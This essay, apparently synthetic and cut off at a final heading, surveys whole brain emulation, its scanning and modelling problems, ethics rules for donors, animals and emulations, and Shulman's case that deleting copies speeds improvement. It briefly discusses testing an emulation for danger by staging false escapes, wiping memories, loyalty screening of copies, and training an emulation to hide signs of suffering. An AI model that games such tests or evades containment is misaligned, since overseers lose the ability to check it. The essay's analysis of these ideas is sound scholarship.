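# Who would lead the development of whole brain emulation, and how safeguards could change it

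## What brain emulation is and why its first developers matter

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. People also call the idea uploading or, as in IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026), a digital twin. Nobody has emulated a human brain. Models of worms, fish larvae and fruit flies exist, but they are crude. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Maximilian Schons describes them as disappointing, with even the worm barely able to crawl.

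Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the technical programme in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap they wrote at Oxford University after a two-day expert workshop in 2007. The roadmap lists the capabilities that emulation needs, sets milestones running from simple invertebrates through mice to a human, and identifies the scientific questions whose answers could make the project fail. The workshop deferred ethics and economics. Other writers have addressed those subjects, and some expect that the developers least restrained by ethical norms will achieve emulation first and improve fastest afterwards. (A developer here is any company, state, laboratory or consortium trying to build emulations.) They reason that scanning, testing, copying, altering and deleting emulated people all raise moral objections, and a developer who ignores the objections has more options.

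### Emulation, simulation and AI trained on data

A simulation matches what a system does. An emulation matches it by reproducing the inner process that makes the system do it. Sandberg and Bostrom put the difference formally. Suppose a brain has a state $x(t)$ that changes by some rule $f$ as inputs $I$ arrive, and produces outputs $O$ through a second function $g$:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

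A program with its own state $X$ and its own rules $F$ and $G$ simulates the brain if, starting from a matching state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if $F = f$ as well, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This definition is too demanding if taken strictly, because brains probably contain chaotic dynamics that would make even an excellent copy drift away from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation then does something the original could have done, though perhaps not what it would have done.

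Artificial intelligence trained on data is simulation rather than emulation, however good it gets. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far less information than the writer's brain. Brain-inspired AI borrows principles from neuroscience without copying any particular person, so it is not emulation either. However, 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* warns that emulation research could help people build brain-inspired AI.

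Whole brain emulation is easy to confuse with "whole-brain model", a term neuroscientists have used since the late 2000s for something much looser. *Functional Whole-Brain Models* (2026) describes these models as using the large-scale wiring between brain regions to generate signals that resemble real recordings, which helps researchers study sleep, disease or the effects of drugs. The biggest brain model so far is also a loose one. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, guided by an MRI scan of its leader's head. The scan was far too coarse to show individual connections, so the team extrapolated the wiring rather than copying a real person's. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, they gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

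Sandberg and Bostrom rank several grades of success in brain emulation. A species-generic emulation can do and learn what humans in general can. An individual emulation resembles the original brain more than it resembles any other, and keeps most of that person's memories and skills. Further questions are whether the emulation can hold down a human job, whether it has experiences, and whether it is the same person as the donor. The economic argument depends only on whether it can do the job. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, notes that a close enough functional copy could replace human workers in almost any mental task, whether or not anyone regards it as having a mind. Many of the moral objections depend on whether it does have a mind, so an emulation could be very valuable to its owner while people still disagreed about whether switching it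 off harmed anyone.

### Scanning the brain and finding the functional model

Building an emulation requires a connectome (a map of the brain's neurons and their connections) and a functional model (the rules for how those neurons respond to inputs and change over time). It also requires a very large computer, but chip makers are improving those for reasons unrelated to emulation.

Schons puts the resolution needed to trace the brain's wiring at 10 to 20 nanometres in each direction. The gap at a synapse, where one neuron passes signals to another, is 20 to 30 nanometres wide. The scanners that doctors use on living patients are far too coarse, because one cubic millimetre of a functional MRI image averages over tens of thousands of neurons. Researchers who want a connectome therefore work on dead tissue. They fix the brain chemically, remove it, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres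 thick, and image every section under an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and follows each neuron from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. Zanichelli and colleagues call the process inherently destructive. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel until cheaper light microscopes can resolve the synapses, but it also starts from fixed tissue.

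Sandberg and Bostrom assumed this "slice-and-dice" approach in 2008 because small-scale versions of it already worked, while scanning a living brain without damage looked hard. They also noted nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas's suggestion that tiny devices inside the brain might one day scan it without damage. Unless such a method is developed, the first person to be emulated will either have died beforehand or die in order to be scanned.

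Even a perfect connectome, or wiring diagram of a brain, would not be enough to emulate it. Biologists have had the connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans*, with its 302 neurons, since 1986, and they still have no convincing digital worm. Electron microscopy reveals little about the receptors, ion channels and chemical messengers that decide how strongly a neuron reacts and when it fires. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) makes this point about FlyWire, an excellent wiring map of the fruit fly's brain that lacks the molecular labels. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) measures how much the missing information matters. Neuroscientists often test a connectome by comparing a model built on the real wiring with the same model on shuffled wiring. They have to choose values for the neurons' unmeasured properties, and different choices can reverse the result.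 This is good evidence that building a functional model is a separate problem that better maps alone will not solve.

One way to fill the gap is to record neurons while the animal is alive. But no one has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once, and recordings from people usually cover a few hundred cells. Modellers can also pick a task they think the circuit performs and adjust the unknown numbers until the model can do it, though a different task may require different numbers. Schons is most hopeful about a third route, which is to record a piece of tissue, scan the same piece with molecular labels, and train AI on many such pairs until it can predict activity from structure. The size of a synapse predicts its strength in mice, which is some encouragement, but Schons still calls the approach speculative and unproven.

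Sandberg and Bostrom were hopeful that developers could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces thought. Developers would need to know the parts, the connections and the local rules, and the behaviour of the whole should follow. This assumes scale separation, meaning that below some level of detail, the fine structure no longer affects what the brain does. Most workshop participants guessed that this level lay somewhere between models of firing neurons and models that also track the chemistry inside them. Emulation of this kind is infeasible if no such level exists. A developer that succeeded could own a working emulation it hardly understood, and the obvious way to improve it would be to change something, run it and see what happened to the emulated person.

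### Copying, speed and saved states

Three properties would make emulations valuable in a way that no human employee is.

The most important feature of an emulation is that it can be copied. Training a surgeon takes decades, but an emulated surgeon could be copied in the time it takes to copy a very large file. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, expect that developing an emulation would take vastly more computing power than running one, so whoever finished first could sell the labour of many copies. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) predicted that if uploading came before human-level AI, cheap copying could bring a sharp transition to a world dominated by uploads, with lower wages and greater total wealth.

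Emulations could also run faster than a brain, given the hardware. Current hardware is too slow: the Fudan model took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. At a hundred times human speed, an emulated engineer would do a year's thinking in under four days. Owners could also run more emulations at lower speed, since a computer that runs one at ten times normal speed should run roughly ten at normal speed. This ratio is only approximate because memory and the links between chips limit large simulations more than raw processing does.

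A saved state is a stored copy of an emulation at one moment, from which its owner can restart it or make more copies. Shulman imagines saving a worker when it is most alert, well rested and fully briefed. The owner would start a new copy from that state for each short task and delete it when the task was done. He thinks this might multiply output several times on jobs that take less than an hour. But it would also mean deleting enormous numbers of short-lived emulations, which raises ethical concerns.

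Together these properties could produce a takeoff, a period in which digital minds go from roughly human ability to far greater economic and technical power. Shulman, relying on Hanson's growth models, describes economies that double every few weeks or less. 80,000 Hours adds that digital people would not age or die, so the values of the early ones might last a very long time. The leader matters because it chooses whose brains to copy and on what terms.

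### Four claims in one

The expectation that unscrupulous developers would lead bundles together four claims, and any of them could fail while the others held.

1. The least constrained developer arrives first. "Least constrained" means that ethical norms limit its choices least, whether through law, funding rules or conscience. Such a developer might find donors sooner or experiment on animals more freely. But it also needs money and knowledge. Sandberg and Bostrom expected extra funding to buy more scanning and computing fairly easily and to do much less for gaps in neuroscience. If those gaps are what delays emulation, a lack of scruples may not help much either.

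2. It improves fastest afterwards. This concerns experiments on emulations that already run, so it could be true even if the first claim is false. A careful consortium might build the first human emulation and then watch a less careful rival overtake it.

3. Its lead compounds during takeoff. If an economy of emulations doubled every three weeks, a developer twelve weeks ahead would be sixteen times the size of its rival when the rival began. That assumes steady growth and no leaks. An emulation is a file, and a rival who stole it would erase much of the lead in an afternoon.

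4. Safeguards could change who leads, or how fast. Rules might slow only the developers who obey them, which would make matters worse. They might also deny the others brains, money, computers or customers.

No human emulation exists, so nobody can test these claims directly. Experience with other contested research is relevant mostly to the first, and the second and third depend far more on theory.

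### Ethical norms and safety norms

All four claims concern ethical norms, which protect the brain donors, laboratory animals and emulations used in the work. Safety norms protect everyone else from what emulations or their owners might do. A developer can follow one kind scrupulously while badly violating the other. The two are easy to confuse because both restrict developers and both sound like responsible conduct.

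The philosophers Bradley and Saad describe such a case, set in 2080, in which a company called OpenMind builds an emulation named Emma from scans of thousands of volunteers. (She starts as an average of many brains, so strictly she is not an emulation of anyone, but the difficulty would be the same if she were.) Once Emma passes certain tests of intelligence, the law requires OpenMind to check in a secure setting that she is not dangerous. To comply, the company secretly places her in virtual situations that set her aims against the interests of humanity. It often lets her believe that she has escaped into the real world, to see what she does. When she chooses badly, the staff erase her memory, adjust her parameters and test her again. They also regularly erase her memory when she behaves well, in case she has begun to plan something. OpenMind has followed the safety norms, but if Emma has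 experiences and interests, it has also repeatedly deceived her and altered her mind without her consent.

Conversely, a developer might treat its emulations well and still publish the software for anyone to run. Its treatment of the emulations would not settle whether publishing is safe. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that this openness would make emulation safer if people can keep the computers involved secure, and perhaps more dangerous if they cannot. They tentatively favour openness.

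So the least constrained developer could be careful about safety. A military laboratory with guarded buildings, isolated computers and exhaustive loyalty tests could satisfy every safety norm on the list and still delete thousands of its emulations.

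## The ethical rules at each step towards a human emulation

Anyone who wants to emulate a person has to obtain a brain, show on animals that the method works, run human emulations that will at first be faulty, and then copy, pause, alter and delete them. *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), by Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, is the best-known early survey of the moral problems these steps raise. It considers animal emulations, human emulations and what both should mean for policy. The law protects brain donors strongly and laboratory animals patchily, but it protects almost nobody once the subject of an experiment is software.

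### Obtaining a human brain

Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, based on an interview with Sandberg, compares destructive scanning to an assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. Consent is more awkward than for an operation with a known success rate, because nobody can tell a brain donor whether emulation will ever work, who will run the result or what they will do with it.

American courts have ruled on a similar case. Thomas Donaldson, a Californian with an incurable brain disease, wanted cryonics technicians to freeze him before he was legally dead, because he feared that by then the disease would have destroyed his brain. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that a judge refused to allow this, and that anyone who helped could face prosecution for murder or for assisting a suicide. Donaldson appealed, and in *Donaldson v. Lungren* (1992) the appeal court expressed sympathy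 but held that he had no constitutional right to be frozen before death or to an assisted suicide.

Assisted dying has since become legal in much of the United States. The Petrie-Flom Center's *New York Enacts Medical Aid in Dying* (2026) reports that New York is the 14th US jurisdiction to allow it and that 100 million Americans now live under such laws. These laws let a terminally ill patient take a lethal prescription, but they do not let anyone operate on the patient first.

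Nectome, a company in Portland, Oregon, has built its method around this restriction. It wants to preserve the brains of terminally ill people so that the information in them can be read out later. Its founder explains the difficulty in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*. With an animal, the team gives an anaesthetic overdose, waits until the animal is deeply unconscious, and switches smoothly from the heart to pumps that push fixative through the brain. With a person, the team has to wait until the patient has swallowed the drugs and someone has declared death. It then has about twelve minutes before the brain is too damaged to preserve well. Nectome's best-preserved human brain so far came from a man of 46 who had chosen an assisted death, and work on it began about 90 minutes afterwards. Fixative never reached parts of it, and the neuroscientist Ken Hayworth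 thinks its wiring can't be traced.

The founder also says that inventing the original method took nine months and adapting it to the law took nine years. This is the clearest evidence that an ethical rule has slowed any part of the work, but it is one person's account of one small company, which also spent those years raising money and changing direction. More importantly, the delay probably hasn't postponed emulation. Even a brain preserved perfectly in 2017 would still be in a freezer, because nobody can yet scan a whole human brain at the necessary resolution.

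Developers may also have to bear this burden only once. Nectome has now published a version of the procedure that starts after death, and its surgeons have connected a pig to the pumps in four and a half minutes. If that works in people, a developer that ignored the law and fixed the brains of living, anaesthetised donors would gain little beyond a more relaxed schedule. The evidence is thin, though. A commenter on Nectome's announcement, *Less Dead*, points out that the study used five pigs and the first two attempts failed. In the same discussion, in spring 2026, Nectome's staff said they had not yet preserved a client.

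Developers can legally choose a convenient place to work. Nectome's staff note that Oregon lets anyone physically in the state use its assisted-dying law, so donors can travel there from abroad. Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026) reports that ethicists worry about pairing assisted death with a commercial service, since it could compromise consent and strain the purpose of the law. A company that earns money when a patient chooses to die has a conflict of interest, even if its staff behave well.

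Institutions can be stricter than the law. In 2018, MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is 100 percent fatal* described how Nectome's team had waited in a rented flat in Portland for a fresh corpse, and had bought an elderly woman's body through a body-donation company. *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup* (Korosec, 2018) reported that MIT ended the contract that April. No law required MIT to do so. Nectome carried on without its prestigious partner, and has since received a $550,000 investment on the recommendation of Andrew Critch, who co-founded the Survival and Flourishing Fund and watched the team preserve a rat.

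The rules become much weaker once the donor is dead. *Huge leap for brain preservation* (Prisco, 2026) reposts a New Scientist article in which Nectome's Borys Wróbel says that clients would have to donate their brains and bodies for scientific research. The main US rules on human research define a human subject as a living individual, so they do not cover work on a dead donor's brain. The EU's data protection regulation also excludes the dead, although member states can add their own rules. A valid donation therefore settles most of the legal questions about the tissue, but not whether the donor agreed to wake up as an early, damaged emulation or to let a company sell copies.

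The rules for research on living people may be a tighter constraint. One way to get a functional model is to record from a donor's neurons before scanning the brain. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, permits research on people only if its importance outweighs the risks and burdens to them, and lets them withdraw at any time. Ethics committees and journals around the world rely on the code, although it is not a law. A committee would be unlikely to let researchers implant many electrodes in a healthy volunteer's brain just to improve an emulation. A military laboratory that answered to no committee could do it, but nobody has estimated how much time that would save.

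### Testing the method on animals

Developers will want to emulate simpler brains before trying a human one. Sloat's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One* reports that Sandberg expects the first attempts to involve animals with well-charted nervous systems, such as pond snails and fruit flies, followed by mice. Monkeys might come next, since their brains are closer to ours. The moral objection is that many animals would suffer or die for a project that may never work.

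The EU has the most detailed rules of the three large research powers. Its 2010 directive protects live vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses, but not snails or flies. Researchers need approval for each project, must avoid using live animals where a satisfactory alternative exists, and normally may not cause severe suffering that is likely to last. They may use monkeys for basic research or for work on serious human disease, but only if no other species would serve the purpose.

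These rules restrict some parts of emulation research much more than others. The directive does not count killing an animal solely for its tissue as a regulated procedure, so it places few limits on a laboratory that only wants a mouse's connectome. It places more limits on recording from the brains of conscious animals for months, which a functional model may need.

In the United States, the Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice bred for research, the species that researchers use most, according to *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022). A separate federal policy covers all vertebrates, but it applies mainly to work that federal health agencies fund or carry out. An American company that maps mouse brains with its own money therefore has no general federal duty to submit its experiments to an ethics committee, though it would have one if it moved on to monkeys.

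China's national ethics-review measures, in force since December 2023, require institutions to review experiments on laboratory animals, normally within 30 days. They also cover research that involves neither people nor animals but might raise ethical risks in areas such as health or public order. On paper, this coverage is broader than anything in the American rules. However, the institutions doing the research usually run the review committees, so the quality of the reviews depends heavily on how seriously those institutions take them.

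Waiting for approval takes up little of a project's total time. European authorities have 40 working days to decide on a complete application, plus 15 more if the project is complicated, or eleven weeks at most. Asimov Press reports that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust expected a full mouse connectome to take up to 17 years, and that newer methods might cut this to about five years at a cost of $100 million. Eleven weeks would add about 4 percent to a five-year project, but only if all the other work had to wait. Refusals could set research back far more, particularly with monkeys, but no source estimates how many useful experiments the committees would turn down.

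### Sandberg's principle of analogy

Researchers who pinch a real mouse's tail have to justify the pain. If a laboratory emulated a mouse, would researchers also have to justify pinching its tail?

Sandberg's principle of analogy, quoted in Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, is that emulations "should be treated as the corresponding animal system absent countervailing evidence". He expects no agreement on whether software can suffer and no easy way to prove it, so the principle is meant to guide a careful person who doesn't know, not to assert that an emulated mouse feels pain. Precautions waste some effort if the emulation feels nothing, but if it does feel pain, a laboratory without them could hurt an enormous number of animals, because it can copy the mouse and repeat the experiment as often as it likes.

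Evidence to the contrary would come from the emulation's own activity. Sandberg's simplest case is a model whose electrical patterns look nothing like the real animal's, which suggests that it is not a close copy. Activity resembling an epileptic seizure might also mean that the model is not conscious, but he finds this case more worrying because the model is getting closer to a working brain. By this standard, today's crude models of worms and flies give little cause for concern.

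Sandberg (2015), in *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, suggests that an experiment too painful for a biological animal may also be too painful for its emulation. Under the principle, a laboratory with a good mouse emulation would have to weigh each painful test against its likely benefit and look for a gentler one. Sandberg also proposes virtual painkillers, which could be better than real ones because the programmer can leave out the signals that correspond to pain. io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, a report on his 2013 talk, adds that the emulation would need a simulated body and surroundings, and that the surroundings might have to be interesting enough to give it a decent life.

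Virtual painkillers make an emulation method harder to validate. Researchers usually check an emulated mouse by comparing it with a real one, and a real mouse reacts to pain. If they remove the pain signals, they can't test that part of the model. They could allow brief, mild pain in the few experiments that need it and block pain in all others, much as laboratories do with living mice.

A bigger problem with the principle is that it copies the gaps in our protection of animals. An emulated fly would have almost no protection because real flies have almost none. An emulated mouse in a privately funded American laboratory would have about as little legal protection as a real mouse there. Chomanski adds that, according to some scholars, the authorities enforce even the existing animal welfare law poorly.

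No major jurisdiction has written the principle into its animal research law. The EU directive protects live animals, not emulations. It requires researchers to use satisfactory alternatives to live animals where they exist, so it could push them towards emulated mice without limiting what they do to those mice. This would probably be good for biological mice, but if emulations can suffer, it would be bad for mice overall, because virtual experiments would be cheaper and there would be far more of them.

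### Running the first human emulations

The first human emulation will probably not run well. The scan may have missed something, or the functional model may be wrong in ways that nobody notices until the emulation wakes up. According to *Does whole brain emulation entail…*, mental disorder in an emulation can come from features of the original brain or from flaws that the builders introduce. Choosing the donor carefully can reduce only the first risk.

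The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, quoted by io9, makes the harshest version of the objection. He describes scientists who ask for money to engineer infants with mental disabilities to study their development. No ethics committee in a democracy should approve this, and Metzinger thinks the first conscious machines could be in the same position as those infants. The machines would suffer from their defects, and no one on the committee would represent them.

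Sandberg applies the principle of analogy here too. If doctors may not switch off a brain-damaged person in a given condition, developers may not switch off an emulation in that condition either. A team that needed a hundred attempts to get one healthy emulation would then have to care for the other 99. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes his warning that the rule could leave "a large number of emulation 'patients'" who use up resources, contribute nothing to the technology and have no realistic hope of a cure.

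The resources needed to keep failed emulations depend heavily on whether pausing them is acceptable. Running 99 emulations takes 99 times the computing power of one, whereas storing 99 saved states takes only disk space. Developers could store the failures and promise to restart them once someone knows how to repair them. If someone keeps that promise, storage is much better than deletion. But Live Science reports that Sandberg was unsure whether storage would be permissible, and doctors could not ordinarily put a person with a comparable injury into storage for fifty years while they worked on a better version of them.

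Selecting the best model raises the problem even when no version is badly damaged. *From Structure to Self* (Koene, 2025) lists discarding imperfect emulations during model selection among the ethical issues on the way to emulation. A developer could try many values for a functional model's unknown parameters, run each version, and keep whichever behaves most like the donor. If the versions are conscious, this tuning means creating people and deleting those who match the donor slightly less well.

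Bradley and Saad consider whether a developer could instead prevent the suffering of Emma, the emulation in their thought experiment. The company could watch for patterns that accompany pain in humans and stop them from occurring in her. But training would take her brain into states that no human brain has been in, and neuroscientists might not know what those felt like. Disabling her capacity for pain altogether would probably damage other abilities. They also observe that the company has a reason to prevent the appearance of suffering rather than suffering itself, and training an emulation not to complain may be easier than preventing its suffering.

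All of this assumes that emulations can have experiences, which some philosophers doubt. Chomanski discusses Eric Mandelbaum's argument that consciousness might depend on the particular hardware of neurons, such as the way they convert information between electrical and chemical forms. In that case, an ordinary emulation might work perfectly and feel nothing, but the objections to how the developer obtained the brain would still stand.

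Sandberg thinks reasoning alone will not settle whether a human emulation would be conscious and feel pain, and that we may have to build one and ask it. Its answer would be weak evidence, however, because a program that reproduces a human brain's behaviour closely enough will report pain in the same circumstances as the human, whether or not it feels any. The experiment would also require running a human emulation before we know whether doing so is wrong.

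Hardly any existing ethical rules apply to emulations. The philosopher John Basl, quoted by Chomanski, observes that research on artificial consciousness, unlike research on animals, has no oversight designed to protect its subjects. An emulation is not clearly a "living individual" under the American research rules. The Declaration of Helsinki covers human participants and identifiable human material and data, which would include a living donor and arguably the scan, but it does not mention emulations. A university could still choose to send the work to its ethics committee. Developers can currently decline a duty of care towards failed emulations, and no source estimates how much accepting one would slow them down.

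### Copying, pausing, altering and deleting

A healthy emulation would still be in an unusually weak position. Whoever controls the computer can erase it, alter its mind or copy it without its knowledge. Chomanski analyses this using the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, by which B is vulnerable to A if B lacks something it needs to flourish, only A can provide it, and A is free to withhold it. An emulation needs computing power to think at all, and it would not outgrow this need as small children outgrow their dependence on adults. If only its developer can supply the computing power, and nothing obliges the developer to do so, the emulation meets all three conditions.

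Chomanski uses a thought experiment to ask whether it is wrong to create someone in this position. A genie offers a man called Balthasar the chance to give a frozen embryo a decent human life, but the person will carry an implant that lets Balthasar change their mood, personality and intelligence, or kill them, by remote control. Accepting is permissible if everyone in Balthasar's world reliably acts justly, but not if everyone is a sadist. Chomanski thinks the answer in our own world is unclear and depends on what restrains the person holding the remote control. On this view, the same emulation project could be acceptable if its developer is well supervised and wrong if the developer is unsupervised.

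Deleting an emulation is hard to judge because it need not resemble ordinary death. Sandberg describes partial deaths, in which someone destroys an emulation and then restores it from a backup, so that it loses only its memories since the backup. Losing an hour this way seems more like a blackout than a death, though the copy about to lose the hour may disagree, especially if the hour contained something it cared about. The loss is greater if no one ever restores the backup.

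An emulation could consent to a dangerous experiment on the understanding that its owner will delete the suffering copy and restart an earlier one. Live Science notes that this would be unacceptable under current views on self-experimentation, which rule out some experiments even with a volunteer. The copy that wakes up in the experiment may also want to change its mind, and its earlier consent means little if it has no way to stop.

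Altering an emulation carries a more predictable risk. Sloat quotes Shulman, who expects that experiments imitating drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes would leave most of the altered emulations impaired or mentally ill, while a few might become more productive. A developer could keep those few and delete the rest. Under the principle of analogy, the developer would instead treat each change as surgery on a patient, with consent and aftercare.

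Pausing an emulation or changing its speed is less dramatic, but could still separate it from everyone it knows. In his 2013 talk, Sandberg asked whether emulations have a right to run in real time so that they can deal with the rest of society. Copying also raises legal questions, such as who is married after a married person makes a copy, and whether a contract signed before the copying binds both the original and the copy. Courts could probably work out answers, as they do when companies split, but they would first have to decide that an emulation can be married or sign a contract.

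### Whether existing law reaches an emulation

UNESCO's member states adopted the newest international text on brains and technology, the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, in November 2025. It covers technologies that measure or alter the nervous system and the privacy of the data they produce, so it is relevant to recording from a donor and perhaps to what a developer does with the scan. It gives no rights to a model built from that scan, and as a recommendation it does not bind states.

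A 2021 amendment to Chile's constitution requires the law to give special protection to brain activity and information derived from it. In 2023 the country's Supreme Court relied on this protection when it ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator. A living Chilean donor might use the same provision to stop a developer from misusing recordings of their brain. An emulation could use it only if a court first accepted that the emulation was a person. Otherwise the provision might even work against the emulation, since the court protected Girardi by having his data deleted.

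The American states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence. A lawyer for an emulation might argue that a copy of a natural brain is not *artificial* intelligence, but that probably wouldn't help, because the same laws also exclude inanimate objects. The laws therefore make it harder for a judge in these states to recognize an emulation as a person.

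A legislature could protect emulations from cruelty without making them legal persons or deciding whether they can vote or own property. Cruelty laws in those states already protect many animals, which are not legal persons there either. None of the American, European or Chilean rules described above protects emulations in this way. China's ethics-review measures come closest, because a committee could treat experiments on a human emulation as research with ethical risks. But the measures include no provision recognizing that the emulation has interests of its own, and a committee could approve the work after considering only its effects on the public.

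Ordinary property and computer-crime laws would apply, but they would protect the laboratory instead of the emulation. An outsider who broke into a laboratory and deleted an emulation would probably commit a crime against the laboratory, but the laboratory could legally delete the same emulation as it could any other file it owns.

The law restricts the early steps more than the later ones, but leaves large gaps even there. A developer can lawfully map a dead volunteer's brain, and in the United States it can run privately funded experiments on mice with little federal oversight. After that, most of the restraint would have to come from the developer's conscience, its staff, its funders or fear of bad publicity. A developer could become the least constrained by deciding that its emulations were only software, without moving abroad or breaking the law.

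## Arguments on whether ignoring ethical norms would speed improvement

A developer that treats its emulations as ordinary software can run experiments on them that nobody could lawfully run on people. Those experiments might improve its emulations faster than a more careful rival could improve its own. The arguments about whether they would come mostly from economics, with some from biology and the history of slavery. In his 2010 paper, Carl Shulman argued that the advantage could be very large. Robin Hanson disputes much of his case. Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan, also an economist, expects owners to treat emulations far worse than Hanson predicts.

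### Copying, testing and deleting

In the first step of Shulman's argument, the owner would restart a worker from its best saved state for every short job. For a longer job, the owner would have one copy read up on the task, save it again, and divide the remaining work among copies of the new saved state. This gets more work out of the same computers, but the gain is one-off, because a worker who already starts every job at its peak can't start any higher. Deleting the copies breaks the norm against killing, though only mildly, since each loses only an hour or so.

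Shulman expects more from experiments on training, because their benefits accumulate. A developer would put thousands or even millions of copies of one emulation through different courses, test them all, and use the best performers as the starting point for the next generation. It would delete the others to free the computers they ran on. Unlike human volunteers, these copies couldn't leave. Some might have lived for months or years between copying and the test, so they would lose much more than an hour of experience.

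The developer could also run brain-alteration experiments, which Shulman expects would harm most copies and improve a few. The experiments would break the norm against deliberately injuring research subjects, and deleting the injured copies would break the duty to look after them. Shulman considers the freedom to delete them essential because they would otherwise use up the computing power needed for the next experiments.

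Finally, a developer could use similar methods to find workers it can trust. It would put copies in staged situations, watch what they did, and inspect their software directly. It would then mass-produce the loyal ones and replace each copy after a limited time, before its values could drift. Doing this secretly breaks norms of honesty and privacy.

An example with invented numbers gives some idea of how much deleting copies could speed improvement. Two developers each have computers that can run 1,000 copies at once. In every round, they give each trial copy slightly different training, after which the copies' productivity varies around the previous level with a standard deviation of 5 percent. The ruthless developer tests 1,000 copies a round and deletes all but the best. The careful developer has to keep every copy running, so it tests only 100 a round, and its computers are full after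 ten rounds.

On average, the best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 lies about 2.5 above it. The ruthless developer therefore gains about 16 percent a round and the careful developer about 12.5 percent. After ten rounds, the productivity of their best workers, as a multiple of the original's, is

$$1.16^{10} \approx 4.4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1.125^{10} \approx 3.2$$

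Ten times as many trials have produced a worker only about 36 percent better. The ruthless developer gains more from having its computers free, which lets it run 1,000 copies of its best worker. The careful developer is still running everyone it tested, and they average about 1.8 times the original's productivity. The ruthless workforce therefore produces about two and a half times as much as the careful one, although retraining the older copies would narrow the gap.

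This advantage disappears if the careful developer may pause its retired copies, because it could then test 1,000 a round and match its rival.

Ethical norms would slow work on brain alterations more than they would slow training, and this is the part of Shulman's argument where the loss of speed is clearest. Suppose that one alteration in a thousand helps. A developer that tries 100 has about a 10 percent chance of finding a useful one, while a developer that tries 1,000 has a 63 percent chance. Pausing the injured copies would free the computers but wouldn't undo the injuries, so a developer that refused to injure its subjects couldn't run the experiment at all.

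Two things would still limit a ruthless developer's lead. Extra copies let a developer try more courses or alterations at once, but they don't shorten each trial. At a hundred times human speed, ten years of surgical training would take any developer more than five weeks. A careful developer could also adopt a technique its rival discovered by harming people, if the technique leaked and worked on other brains. Shulman expects some discoveries to transfer to unrelated emulations and others to depend on quirks of the brain the developer experimented on. The more the discoveries depend on such quirks, the longer the ruthless developer would keep its lead.

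### Willing workers

Shulman predicts the rise of "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are willing to die for the group's shared aims. A member would accept deletion because other copies would carry on its projects, much as a soldier might accept death for a country. Shulman therefore doesn't assume that owners would have to force emulations to accept deletion.

Some people already hold views that would make this easier. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is that some future person is psychologically connected to you, and a copy could be. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds a functionally identical copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Someone who takes the first view might not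 mind being deleted and replaced by last night's copy. But a superorganism would often require its members to die for the sake of a copy that already exists and has its own life, and the survey didn't ask about that.

Competition could then spread this attitude even if few people held it at first. Shulman expects owners to make more copies until an emulation's wages barely cover the rent on its computer. At that point a family of copies that was even slightly more productive could outbid the others for hardware, and emulations that wanted to live for themselves could no longer afford it. A superorganism could also limit its copying to keep its wages up, and spend the profits on further experiments. An ordinary developer would have to rely on patents and copyright to stop others from copying its best workers.

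The developer that gains most from this is one with willing workers, and such a developer needn't be unscrupulous. If a volunteer understands what will happen and each copy still agrees when it is due to be deleted, the developer has a reasonable defence against the charge of killing. So unless the consent is flawed or doesn't make the deletions acceptable, Shulman's argument doesn't support the claim that unethical developers improve fastest.

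In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, the journal version of the paper that introduced Emma, Bradley and Saad (2025) give reasons to think the consent would often be flawed. A developer can't obtain an emulation's consent to the process that makes it willing, because that process has to start before the emulation is willing. Informed consent is also impossible if the developer needs to deceive the emulation. They discuss the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza's thought experiment about Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft built to want above all to dive into the Sun and send back what it learns. Even though the probe volunteers happily, they find the case morally doubtful, particularly if the mission is trivial or the probe never had a chance to reconsider its values.

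These objections are stronger against Emma's developer than against the developers Shulman describes. Emma began as an average of thousands of brains, so there was nobody to ask beforehand. An emulation of one person has a donor, who might have held Parfit's view for decades. But Shulman also expects developers to make their emulations more willing by testing different kinds of persuasion on copies, and the objections apply fully to any willingness added that way.

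### Who would volunteer first

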